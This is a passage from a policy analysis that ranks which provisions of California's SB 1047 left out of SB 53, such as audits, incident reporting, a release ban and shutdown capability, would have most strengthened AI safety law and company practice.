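This section ranks the omissions by how much each would have added to California's law and to companies' practice at the end of 2026. The ranking assumes that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, that smaller incidents will usually come before one, and that companies mostly obey a clear legal duty when somebody checks.

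1. The annual audit. It would have made almost every other duty easier to enforce, and an auditor could have found problems that the company had missed or played down.
2. Near-miss reports within 72 hours, including reports of stolen weights. These would cost little, but a company has to recognise an incident and admit to it, so they depend partly on the audit.
3. The ban on use or release at unreasonable risk, with the duty of care and court orders before harm. No other omitted provision would have stopped a company from releasing a model it knew to be too dangerous.
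4. Cybersecurity before training. It mattered a great deal for theft and little for anything else.
5. Whistleblower protection for all employees and for contractors. It is cheap, and an insider may be the only person who can expose a secret project.
6. The full shutdown capability. Its main value lay in making companies write down in advance when they would use it.
7. Customer checks by computing clusters. They dealt with a real blind spot, but buyers could have evaded them.
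8. Fines and damages. They come late, and victims can already sue.

Ranking the smaller fines last is open to challenge. The San Francisco Public Press calculates that SB 53's maximum fine comes to $20,000 a life for an event with 50 casualties, which sounds like a serious weakness. Tsalidis argues that even a small fine has an effect, because without any penalty companies would have "absolutely no reason to comply". She is probably right, but SB 53 does include a fine, and SB 1047's larger fines would have applied only after harm or an imminent threat.

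The audit is the most important omission only if the auditor has a worthwhile standard to check against. SB 1047's auditor would have checked a company against legal duties. If California restored only the audit, the auditor would check the company against a framework that the company had written and could weaken. The auditor would still find violations of that framework, but would not judge whether the framework was adequate.

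The weakest premise is that smaller incidents will come first and that somebody will act on them. California had a lot of evidence by September 2026, but as of early December the Legislature had still not changed the law. A released model might help somebody make a biological weapon without any earlier warning sign, and nobody can recall the model if its weights are public. If the first clear sign of danger is likely to be the catastrophe itself, the release ban should move to the top of the list.
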